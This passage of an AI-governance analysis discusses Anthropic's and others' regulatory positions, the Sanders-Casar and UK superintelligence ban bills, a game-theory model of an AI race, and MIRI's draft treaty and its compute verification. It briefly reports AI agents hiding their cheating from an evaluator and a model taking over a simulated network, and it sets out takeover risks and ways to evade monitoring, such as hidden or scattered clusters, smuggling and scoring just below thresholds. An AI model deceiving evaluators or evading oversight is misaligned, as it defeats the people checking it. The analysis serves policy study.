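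Le Pogam also fears the agency itself. He says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but ignores the problem of aligning the officials who could switch it off. Dean Ball made a related objection before Anthropic published its June framework. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he says a licensing regime would concentrate too much power over so general a technology, and he would leave much of the verification of companies' safety claims to private bodies. Private verifiers would reduce officials' power, as Ball wants, but increase the influence of the network that Hot Air distrusts. A public regulator with published criteria and a right of appeal seems the better compromise, provided it can act while an appeal is pending.

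Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, does not object to most of Amodei's ideas. In October he called the draft bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He was much harsher after the November essay, saying that the draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had ever supported and that it attempted none of what the essay describes. He also said the company's lobbying is consistent with that of a developer that wants to reach recursive self-improvement with as little democratic oversight as possible.

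This goes too far. The draft did include independent evaluation and a way to suspend a model's internal use, although its reported terms had no waiting period, embedded evaluators or capability thresholds. Anthropic has also backed state safety laws and a group that campaigns for stronger safeguards. Still, Bullock is right that a draft bill is better evidence than an essay of what a company will accept.

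Amodei has promised that passing as much of his plan as possible will be one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will in practice oppose strong bills. To test this, he suggests that someone write the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. The same test would suit OpenAI, which asks for mandatory rules while its president helps to fund a campaign for lighter ones.

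## The bills to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, legislators in London and Washington introduced bills that would make it a crime to build superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, sponsored the American one. Neither is likely to become law soon, but both had to define in legal terms what nobody may build.

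### Earlier calls for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. According to a signatory writing for RUSI, a British defence think tank, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, along with more than 800 other prominent figures. The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agree, or how much public support is enough.

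Anthony Aguirre of the same institute had proposed a more specific target in his March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would bar systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Companies could still build intelligent but narrow programs, such as one that predicts the shapes of proteins. The difficulty is that autonomy is easy to add, since a developer can turn a general chatbot into an agent by giving it tools and letting it run. Aguirre also proposed hard caps of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations a second for running it.

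### The Sanders-Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act contains a permanent ban on some AI systems and a temporary pause on others. The table is based on *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026).

| Rule | What it covers | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Permanently |
| Pause | Developing systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | From enactment until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules |
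| Charter | Companies that build or sell such systems | After the pause |

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence during September. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, first covered any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. The first wording would have banned AGI, which by definition matches people, while the second would allow an AGI that was no better than people at most things.

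The other part of the definition covers any system that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government, and a system that meets either part counts as superintelligence.

The pause would affect far more companies than the ban. Its threshold is the same as the one for the EU's systemic-risk duties, and a hundredth of Aguirre's cap. By CSIS's count, developers had already trained about eighteen models that large by May 2026. The EU requires a developer that crosses the threshold to test and report, while this bill would require it to stop.

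The sponsors set no end date for the pause, and federal agencies can take years to write rules. Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in January 2019 to create a new licensing route for reactors, and the commission finished in March 2026. A president who opposed the law would prolong the pause by leaving the new department unstaffed, but could end it sooner by filling the department with sympathetic officials and issuing weak rules.

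After the pause, companies would submit plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department, advised by a board of scientists, would monitor frontier systems at every stage.

The bill would also cover dangerous capabilities short of superintelligence, but its sponsors describe this part in two ways. Casar told reporters that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. In the sponsors' summaries, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands or attacking computers without permission. The difference is large, because many existing models would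 probably be illegal if a capacity for deception were enough for a ban. OpenAI's agents, for example, tried to hide their cheating from an evaluator.

Removing a capability is also harder than the summaries suggest. Developers can train a model to refuse a request or to perform badly at a task, but further training often restores the ability. The skills that let a model break into a network also help it find and fix security flaws.

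The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Officials could do this if they found the weights before anyone ran the model. If the system were already running and met the second part of the definition, they would be trying to delete something able to overthrow the government. The provision is therefore useful only if the monitoring detects a superintelligence before it runs.

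Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence and using export controls to hinder its development abroad.

### The British bill

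ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, written with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't compare machines with people. The bill Sobel introduced on 8 September uses the same wording, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

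The draft identifies three kinds of precursor. Computing power is a precursor resource, and its main suppliers would have to record who uses it and for what. The precursor skills are hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology, each without meaningful human direction. Automated AI research is a precursor "accelerant", and pursuing it would itself be a crime.

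Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed a superintelligence, or helped to, could go to prison for life, and good intentions would not be a defence. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court would normally order the model, its training data and the hardware to be destroyed.

These offences cover much more than superintelligence, because deliberately improving a precursor skill counts as helping to develop superintelligence. One such skill is acquiring money, which includes running a business that earns enough to buy services. A British start-up that trained an agent to run an online shop by itself could therefore be committing a crime that carries a life sentence. Prosecutors presumably wouldn't charge the start-up, but a law this severe shouldn't depend on their restraint. The "surgical" bill that ControlAI's *Campaign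 Statement* asks for would need a much narrower list of precursor skills.

The rule on AI research has the opposite weakness. An AI system counts as acting autonomously only if nobody specified or approved its aims and methods before each important stage. The draft discounts "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement for the precursor skills, but it has no such wording for research. A company might therefore stay within the law by having an employee approve every AI-written research plan without reading it.

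The enforcement powers are better designed. The home secretary could order a company to stop an activity for up to six months at a time if a model's precursor skills posed a material risk to national security, even if the company had broken no law. The order could cover training and internal use. Inspectors could also test a model without letting the developer watch or keep the results, which would make it harder for the company to train its next model to pass. The prohibitions would bind the Crown, so the British army couldn't build a superintelligence either.

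Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, is an obvious company for Britain to regulate. The draft covers any project that does a substantial part of its technical or organisational work in the country, so the company couldn't escape it just by using American data centres, but could by moving its researchers abroad.

### What the British government will do

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In December 2025, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025) was still arguing for a bill to impose such rules, with the AI Security Institute as regulator. In June 2026, peers again called for AI legislation in a debate published by Parallel Parliament (2026).

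The government won't support Sobel's bill but is exploring narrower measures against national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Backbenchers' bills very rarely become law without government support. The narrower measures could still fulfil the manifesto promise if they covered training and internal use, but measures limited to hacking or weapons would leave out loss of control.

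### Four hard cases

The American ban applies to a system that exceeds people in "most domains", so whether a model is legal can depend on how someone lists the domains. A model might outperform every mathematician but be unable to manage a project. If the list has ten domains and the model beats people in five of them, including science, it is legal. If the department then splits science into physics, chemistry and biology, the same model beats people in seven of twelve and becomes illegal.

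The British definition avoids counting domains, but it could cover a very narrow system. For example, a model that could only break the codes protecting military communications might well qualify, even though nobody would normally call it superintelligent.

Whether the American bill would ban a large team of weaker agents would depend on whether a court treated the team as one AI system. Each agent might be worse than a skilled person at most tasks, while a million of them working together could do more than any government department. The British test fits such a team better because it depends on what a system can do to the authorities, and a coordinated team can reasonably count as a system. But under that test, a model that is legal when ten copies work together could be illegal when a million do, and the developer may not know how many copies its customers are running.

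A similar problem arises when a model can be made more dangerous with little extra computation. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 operations and publishes the weights, and someone else uses another 10^24 to make it far more dangerous. The extra training takes 1% of the original computation and a tenth of the amount that triggers the American pause. The sponsors' first summary covered systems that someone could "easily" modify, but the description of the introduced bill omits that wording. Restoring it would help only if the law set a limit on the cost of modification, and even then a developer couldn't foresee every technique that others might invent. Under the British draft, the company could be guilty of recklessly helping to develop a superintelligence, depending on what it knew and what precautions it had taken.

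Whether the bills cover the best public models of December 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, depends on which humans the models are compared with. They outperform an average person answering written questions in most academic subjects, so a prosecutor could argue that they are already illegal. But they are probably legal if the standard is professionals doing their own jobs, because Naam's figures show AI failing often at real tasks that take a person more than about a quarter of an hour. The sponsors' summaries don't specify which comparison applies. The 2025 statement was clearer, since it described machines that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

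Neither model could plausibly overthrow a government. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's simulated company network, but no human defenders were present. But the British draft would probably bar a company from training successors to these models, because a better general model is nearly always a better hacker.

Sobel used a different definition in his earlier proposal for emergency shutdowns of data centres. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, that proposal described systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system would have to be able to do all three, which would exclude today's models but might also exclude later ones until it was too late to act.

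### The argument for a ban

Supporters of a ban argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. Sobel told Parliament that one built in Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that opposes the American bill, replies that many of the worst risks remain speculative and that safety research should continue alongside development. In 2026 developers couldn't reliably contain much weaker systems, which supports Sobel's view of the current science. But those failures don't show that the problem is permanent, which is a reason to prefer the 2025 statement's conditional prohibition to a ban with no conditions for lifting it. Congress could repeal a permanent ban, but the American bill doesn't indicate what evidence would justify repeal.

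The case for a ban also depends on whether the benefits of superintelligence can wait. ITIF expects more capable AI to speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Casar says he is also excited about medical breakthroughs and that the bill wouldn't pause all AI. His reply is fairly convincing for the permanent ban, which would leave specialised systems alone, but less so for the pause, which would halt work on the next general models, including those that scientists would use. If superintelligence is decades away, the ban would delay few benefits in the meantime, but the pause would delay the same benefits however far away superintelligence is.

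Another objection is that others will build superintelligence anyway. ITIF says China won't stop just because the United States does, and Casar acknowledges that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a domestic pause without an international agreement. Both bills would require the government to seek such an agreement, though how anyone could verify it is a separate question. Sobel also responds, in PoliticsHome, that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would endanger the country that built it, so no country could possess and use it as a weapon.

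That answer depends on the premise that nobody can control a superintelligence. If that is true, a country gains nothing by building one first, and a ban at home removes one source of danger even if a rival continues. But if the first country to build one could control it, holding back alone might be a disaster. A government unsure which is true has reason to seek an international agreement before it accepts a long pause, though Sanders and Casar would say there is no time for that.

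Secret domestic development is a smaller problem for now, because the largest training runs need data centres that are hard to hide. The problem will grow if better methods let a small group train equally capable systems with much less computing. The British draft tries to prepare for this by protecting whistleblowers and reducing the liability of people who report their own accidents.

A more serious objection is that the terms are vague, especially in the American bill. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and a defendant facing 20 years in prison could argue that "most domains" fails that standard. The department could publish a list of tests, but developers would then have a reason to keep their systems' scores just below the passing mark. After Congress banned certain rifles by their features in 1994, manufacturers removed the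 listed features and sold very similar guns.

Even with perfect definitions, a company might not know it was about to break the law, because it learns what a model can do only after training it. If superintelligence began at 100 points on some test, one generation could improve by as much as 25 points, and the test could be wrong by 5, a company would have to stop at 70 to be sure of staying legal. The practical limit would therefore be well below the one in the statute, and nobody knows how large the jumps really are or what score would mark superintelligence.

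This is the best argument for regulating precursors and for a pause, since both take effect before anyone builds superintelligence. It is also why critics can say that a ban on superintelligence would in practice ban many systems that aren't superintelligent. Supporters should accept that description and openly defend the safety margin. A wide margin is reasonable for a mistake that nobody could reverse, but legislators should choose its size knowingly. The 10^25 threshold looks too low because it covers models well behind the frontier, which Aguirre's cap would allow.

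Narrower rules on automated AI research have an advantage here because they depend on how a company works, not on how intelligent its next model will be. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. An inspector could check whether people choose the experiments and understand the results. This would be difficult, but easier than measuring how close a model is to superintelligence.

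Sanders would sooner have people call him an alarmist than be "asleep at the wheel" as a father and grandfather. His office points out that major AI companies have said they would halt or pause development if their systems became difficult to operate safely. That is a fair reply to companies that call any halt unthinkable. But it doesn't settle where a law should draw the line, and the companies' own promises are no more precise about that.

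### The bills' prospects

The Sanders-Casar bill will lapse in January along with the others. Casar said it should be a top priority for Democrats if they won both chambers, and they have since won both. But it goes much further than bills that already have trouble getting 60 votes in the Senate. Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", so Congress would almost certainly have to override a veto to enact the bill.

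People who share the sponsors' fears do not all support the bill either. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). One of them, the DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, thinks the present path will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. But the Alliance for Secure AI, which also takes superintelligence seriously, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban, preferring "a more measured approach".

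The sponsors may have more influence on the 2028 presidential campaign than on the next Congress. Possible candidates were already publishing AI plans in September, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, have united against data centres. The limits on recursive self-improvement have the best chance of becoming law sooner, because Lori Trahan's draft already contains disclosure and audit rules on the subject, and Congress could pass those without agreeing on a definition of superintelligence.

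## Agreements between states and how compliance could be checked

Opponents of national limits on superintelligence often argue that another country will build it anyway. President Trump and Republican leaders in Congress have used this argument against strict domestic rules. A treaty would answer it if each side could check that the other was complying. No such treaty exists as of December 2026. The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI risks and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears superintelligence, has drafted a much stricter agreement that it thinks the two countries need.

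### The race argument, premise by premise

The case for racing to build superintelligence assumes that rivals will build it whatever one country does, that the first to have it will gain a lasting advantage, that the winner can control what it builds, and that nobody could verify a promise to stop.

China's progress supports the first premise. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked fourth among 189 models in an independent comparison, as Zhou Li points out in a September essay on AI governance. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains MIRI's draft, estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. But both figures come from a situation in which China faces no limits, so they are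 little help in predicting what it would do if an agreement stopped both countries from racing.

The second premise is most plausible if AI greatly speeds up its own development. A six-month lead means little when progress is slow, but if research ran ten times as fast, it would be worth five years of progress at the old rate, which might be enough to disarm a rival. The rival could still steal the model's weights or attack the data centres before the advantage became decisive. Very fast progress would also make the leader less likely to keep control of its AI, even as it made winning more valuable, because there would be little time to study each new model.

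Several people close to the leading developers doubt the third premise. Paul Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and used to lead safety at the US government's main AI agency. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can (Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

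GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* describes a more careful version of the race argument. Buchanan, a former White House AI adviser, wants the United States to build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first. His plan doesn't assume that control comes automatically, but it does assume that the leader will recognise when to slow down and that its companies will then stop racing one another. If the lead is only six months, it would also leave little time for safety work.

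Whether the fourth premise is true depends on what the parties promise. Inspectors could probably detect a very large training run, because it needs a building full of chips, but they would find it much harder to detect a few researchers working on a better method.

### When self-interest favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to examine when a moratorium would serve a state's own interest. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause, and a state that pauses takes every precaution. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence and ruining both countries.

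The paper keeps the risk at 15% and varies how bad a catastrophe would be. This simplified example instead varies how large the countries believe the risk is. Two equally strong countries each value a safe win at 100, a safe win by the rival at 0 and a catastrophe at −200. If both race or neither does, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 80% of the time. The figures are the average payoff to one country.

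| Believed chance of catastrophe if the winner raced | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Its best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 50 | 68 | 12 | 37.5 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 20% | 50 | 32 | −12 | 0 | Do what the rival does |
| 40% | 50 | −16 | −44 | −50 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

For example, a country that believes the risk is 20% and races while its rival pauses has an expected payoff of 0.8 × (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200) = 32. That is less than the 50 it would get by pausing too.

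At 5%, both countries race even though each would be better off if both paused, which is the trap in the race argument. Above 12.5%, a country does best to pause if its rival pauses, so an agreement can hold if each side trusts the other or can check that it is complying. Above about 33%, a country should pause even if its rival doesn't. These thresholds depend heavily on how bad the catastrophe is. If it counts as −2,000 instead of −200, they fall to about 2% and 7%.

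The example also shows that persuading only one government is dangerous. If one country believes the risk is 40% and the other believes it is 5%, the second races while the first pauses.

Roussel and colleagues derive similar thresholds for the cost of catastrophe, C, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win. A country should pause in response to a pausing rival if:

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

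Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and s is the chance that a racing winner stays in control, which is 0.85. P is the country's chance of winning if both make the same choice. B is the boost from racing, which equals (1 − s) divided by a measure of uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. For two equal countries in a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty (0.1), B is 1.5 and the threshold is:

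6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 1.6

Both countries race below 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, each wants to match the other, and above 8.9 both pause. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the first threshold drops to about 0.8, so anything that reassures the loser makes a pause easier to reach.

A large lead changes the result. If the leading country would win 88% of the time when both race, the same formulas imply that it should pause whatever its rival does once C exceeds about 1.4, but the country behind joins the pause only above 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower tries to overtake it. So if the United States is well ahead, an agreement depends more on how much China fears superintelligence than on how much the United States does.

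The model may overstate the value of a pause because it assumes that if both countries pause, one of them eventually gets a safe superintelligence at full value, however long that takes. A government that expects a ban to last for decades would value the pause at less than 50. The model also treats each state as a single rational actor that makes one choice. The paper predicts that adding more competitors would leave less room for a moratorium.

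The paper argues that governments increasingly see the danger, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. The evidence for this is weak. It includes President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump had already revoked when the paper was written. The paper's model is more useful. In it, racing isn't always the rational choice, and over a wide range of beliefs the outcome depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing.

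### MIRI's draft agreement

Researchers proposed similar treaties before MIRI did. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), for example, already borrowed from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI's treaty is much more detailed, with fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council that acts only when both agree, and a technical body would run the inspections. Other countries could join later.

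The limits on training are far lower than those in any national bill. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level that would trigger the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill, and further training of existing models above 10^23 operations. Runs above 10^22 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the code used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. They would allow exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

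Most of the checking would focus on chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, powerful AI chips made by Nvidia, would have to move into a declared facility or become one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would register these clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies are able to make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build.

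The controls on research are the most unusual part. They would cover better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for spreading training across many sites, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Work on narrow uses such as drug discovery could continue. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

If a country or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres. The Executive Council would then review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

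The agreement would have no end date. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that members would review it every three years, and that a country could leave with 12 months' notice. The country would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including years of success in alignment research, an expert consensus that the methods work, and a single project under global monitoring.

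### What inspectors could see

The table shows how quickly a hidden cluster could reach the prohibited level, using the draft's optimistic assumptions about how efficiently the chips run.

| Cluster size (H100 equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 operations | How easily others could find it | When the authors expect to have it registered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Easily, from its size and power use | Day 1 |
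| 10,000 | About 28 hours | Probably easily | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | With difficulty | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | With great difficulty | Year 2 |

Each H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat of a site that size. A thousand chips need only 0.7 megawatts, which an ordinary factory could conceal. The last row also shows that the 120-day deadline is unrealistic for the smallest clusters.

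Smuggled chips are a serious problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If inspectors missed 1% of the lower figure, whoever held those 1,000 chips could complete a prohibited training run in 12 days. Sales records, informers and repair shops might reveal some smuggled chips, but a state that wanted to hide them could obstruct all these methods.

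Scattering chips across small sites is another way to evade the limits. Fifty groups of 16 chips would each be small enough to stay outside a declared facility. Together they could reach 10^24 operations in about 15 days if they worked as efficiently as a single cluster. The draft forbids linking them for this purpose, but inspectors might not notice. Slow connections make such training inefficient today, which is why the draft calls for an end to research that would improve it.

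Better algorithms would weaken the limits even if nobody cheated. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, a model that now takes 16 chips two years to train would take them nine days. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computing at once. Without controls on research, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers.

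At a declared facility, inspectors could monitor power, heat and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the work to check that the operator had described it honestly. Training in 2025 needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model. A data centre with only slow cables could therefore run existing models for customers but not train new ones. Chips that can report their own use securely might reduce the need for visits, but Scher and colleagues expect them to take another two to five years to develop.

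Checking what a permitted model is working on is much harder. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in 2025, they judged that existing models didn't obviously seem able to advance superintelligence through their own research. METR's study a year later found that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress. A treaty signed now would need checks on how people use existing models as well as on how they train new ones, which Scher and colleagues concede would be more invasive. Their claim that the agreement would be sufficient "if implemented today" is less convincing now than it was in 2025. Interviewing researchers will also reveal less as AI does more of the research.

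### Cheating, concentrated power and permanence

A treaty doesn't have to catch every violation to be useful. A government considering a secret project would have to weigh the risk of exposure by defectors, engineers and foreign spies, and MIRI's draft treaty offers informers asylum. But inspecting a suspected secret site would require the consent of the whole Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft needs a rule like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote against it.

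Enforcement is also weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as one precedent for military action, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor China could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. Each would have to rely on its rival's fear of superintelligence, or on the threat to resume its own AI work.

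The draft would work better against countries outside the coalition. In response to the objection that these countries would race ahead, MIRI's Technical Governance Team points out that a coalition would control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This argument is convincing while the chip supply chain stays narrow, but China is building its own supply chain.

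Critics can also object that the agreement would concentrate power. Two governments would decide what AI everyone else may build, and officials would monitor scientists who had committed no crime. Scher and colleagues answer that without an agreement, one to ten people might control a superintelligence. This assumes someone could control it, which they think unlikely with present methods. A better answer is that countries can limit what inspectors see and do. The draft does some of this by leaving chips in private hands and restricting what inspectors may share, but it has no independent court where a researcher or small country could appeal.

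The restrictions might also never end. Changing the agreement requires both leading members to consent, and either could refuse because the restrictions suited it. The condition that experts reach a consensus is vague enough to justify refusing for decades. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how long alignment research will take, and that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short. They would let leaders end the restrictions early if the evidence justified it. A fixed term that members had to renew would guard against permanent restrictions, but each renewal date would give countries a reason to prepare for a race. Agreeing in advance on specific tests for lifting the restrictions seems better, though nobody has written them.

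### Where diplomacy stands

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. They reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but their governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" for AI.

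The announcement did not say what counts as an incident or who would answer a call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. He said both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal requirement, so if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the US government might not know about it when China called.

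The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control and guard against its safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA found no written statement that included this.

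China's official language on AI risk has become stronger. A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals of its own and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. The essay doesn't call for slowing down, and it may express only the journal's view. Meanwhile, the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Earlier in November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for an AI system's whole life. If those standards cover training and internal use, they could go further than American federal law.

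Mistrust limits how far the talks can go. China suspects that proposals to slow development could be used to hold it back, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Such controls may preserve America's lead, but they also encourage smuggling and give China a reason to build its own supply chain. Both would make it harder to verify a treaty based on counting chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

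The United Nations is unlikely to provide a way around this. Its scientific panel on AI can assess evidence, as it did with the 2026 breaches, but it can't inspect data centres or limit what a country builds. Trump also opposes any international regulation of AI. An agreement between the two leading countries is more likely, because each could treat it as a matter of its own security.

MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt its draft agreement all at once. It proposes that they first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, start tracking chips domestically and pay for research on verification. In the second stage, they would set up secure communication and give each other advance notice of major training runs. Negotiations over limits would come after that. The incident channel could become part of the second stage, and notice of training runs would be a sensible addition,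 since it doesn't reveal model weights and gives inspectors something to compare with their own estimates of power and chip use. The US would need a domestic notification rule, like the EU's, before it could give China a reliable list of training runs.
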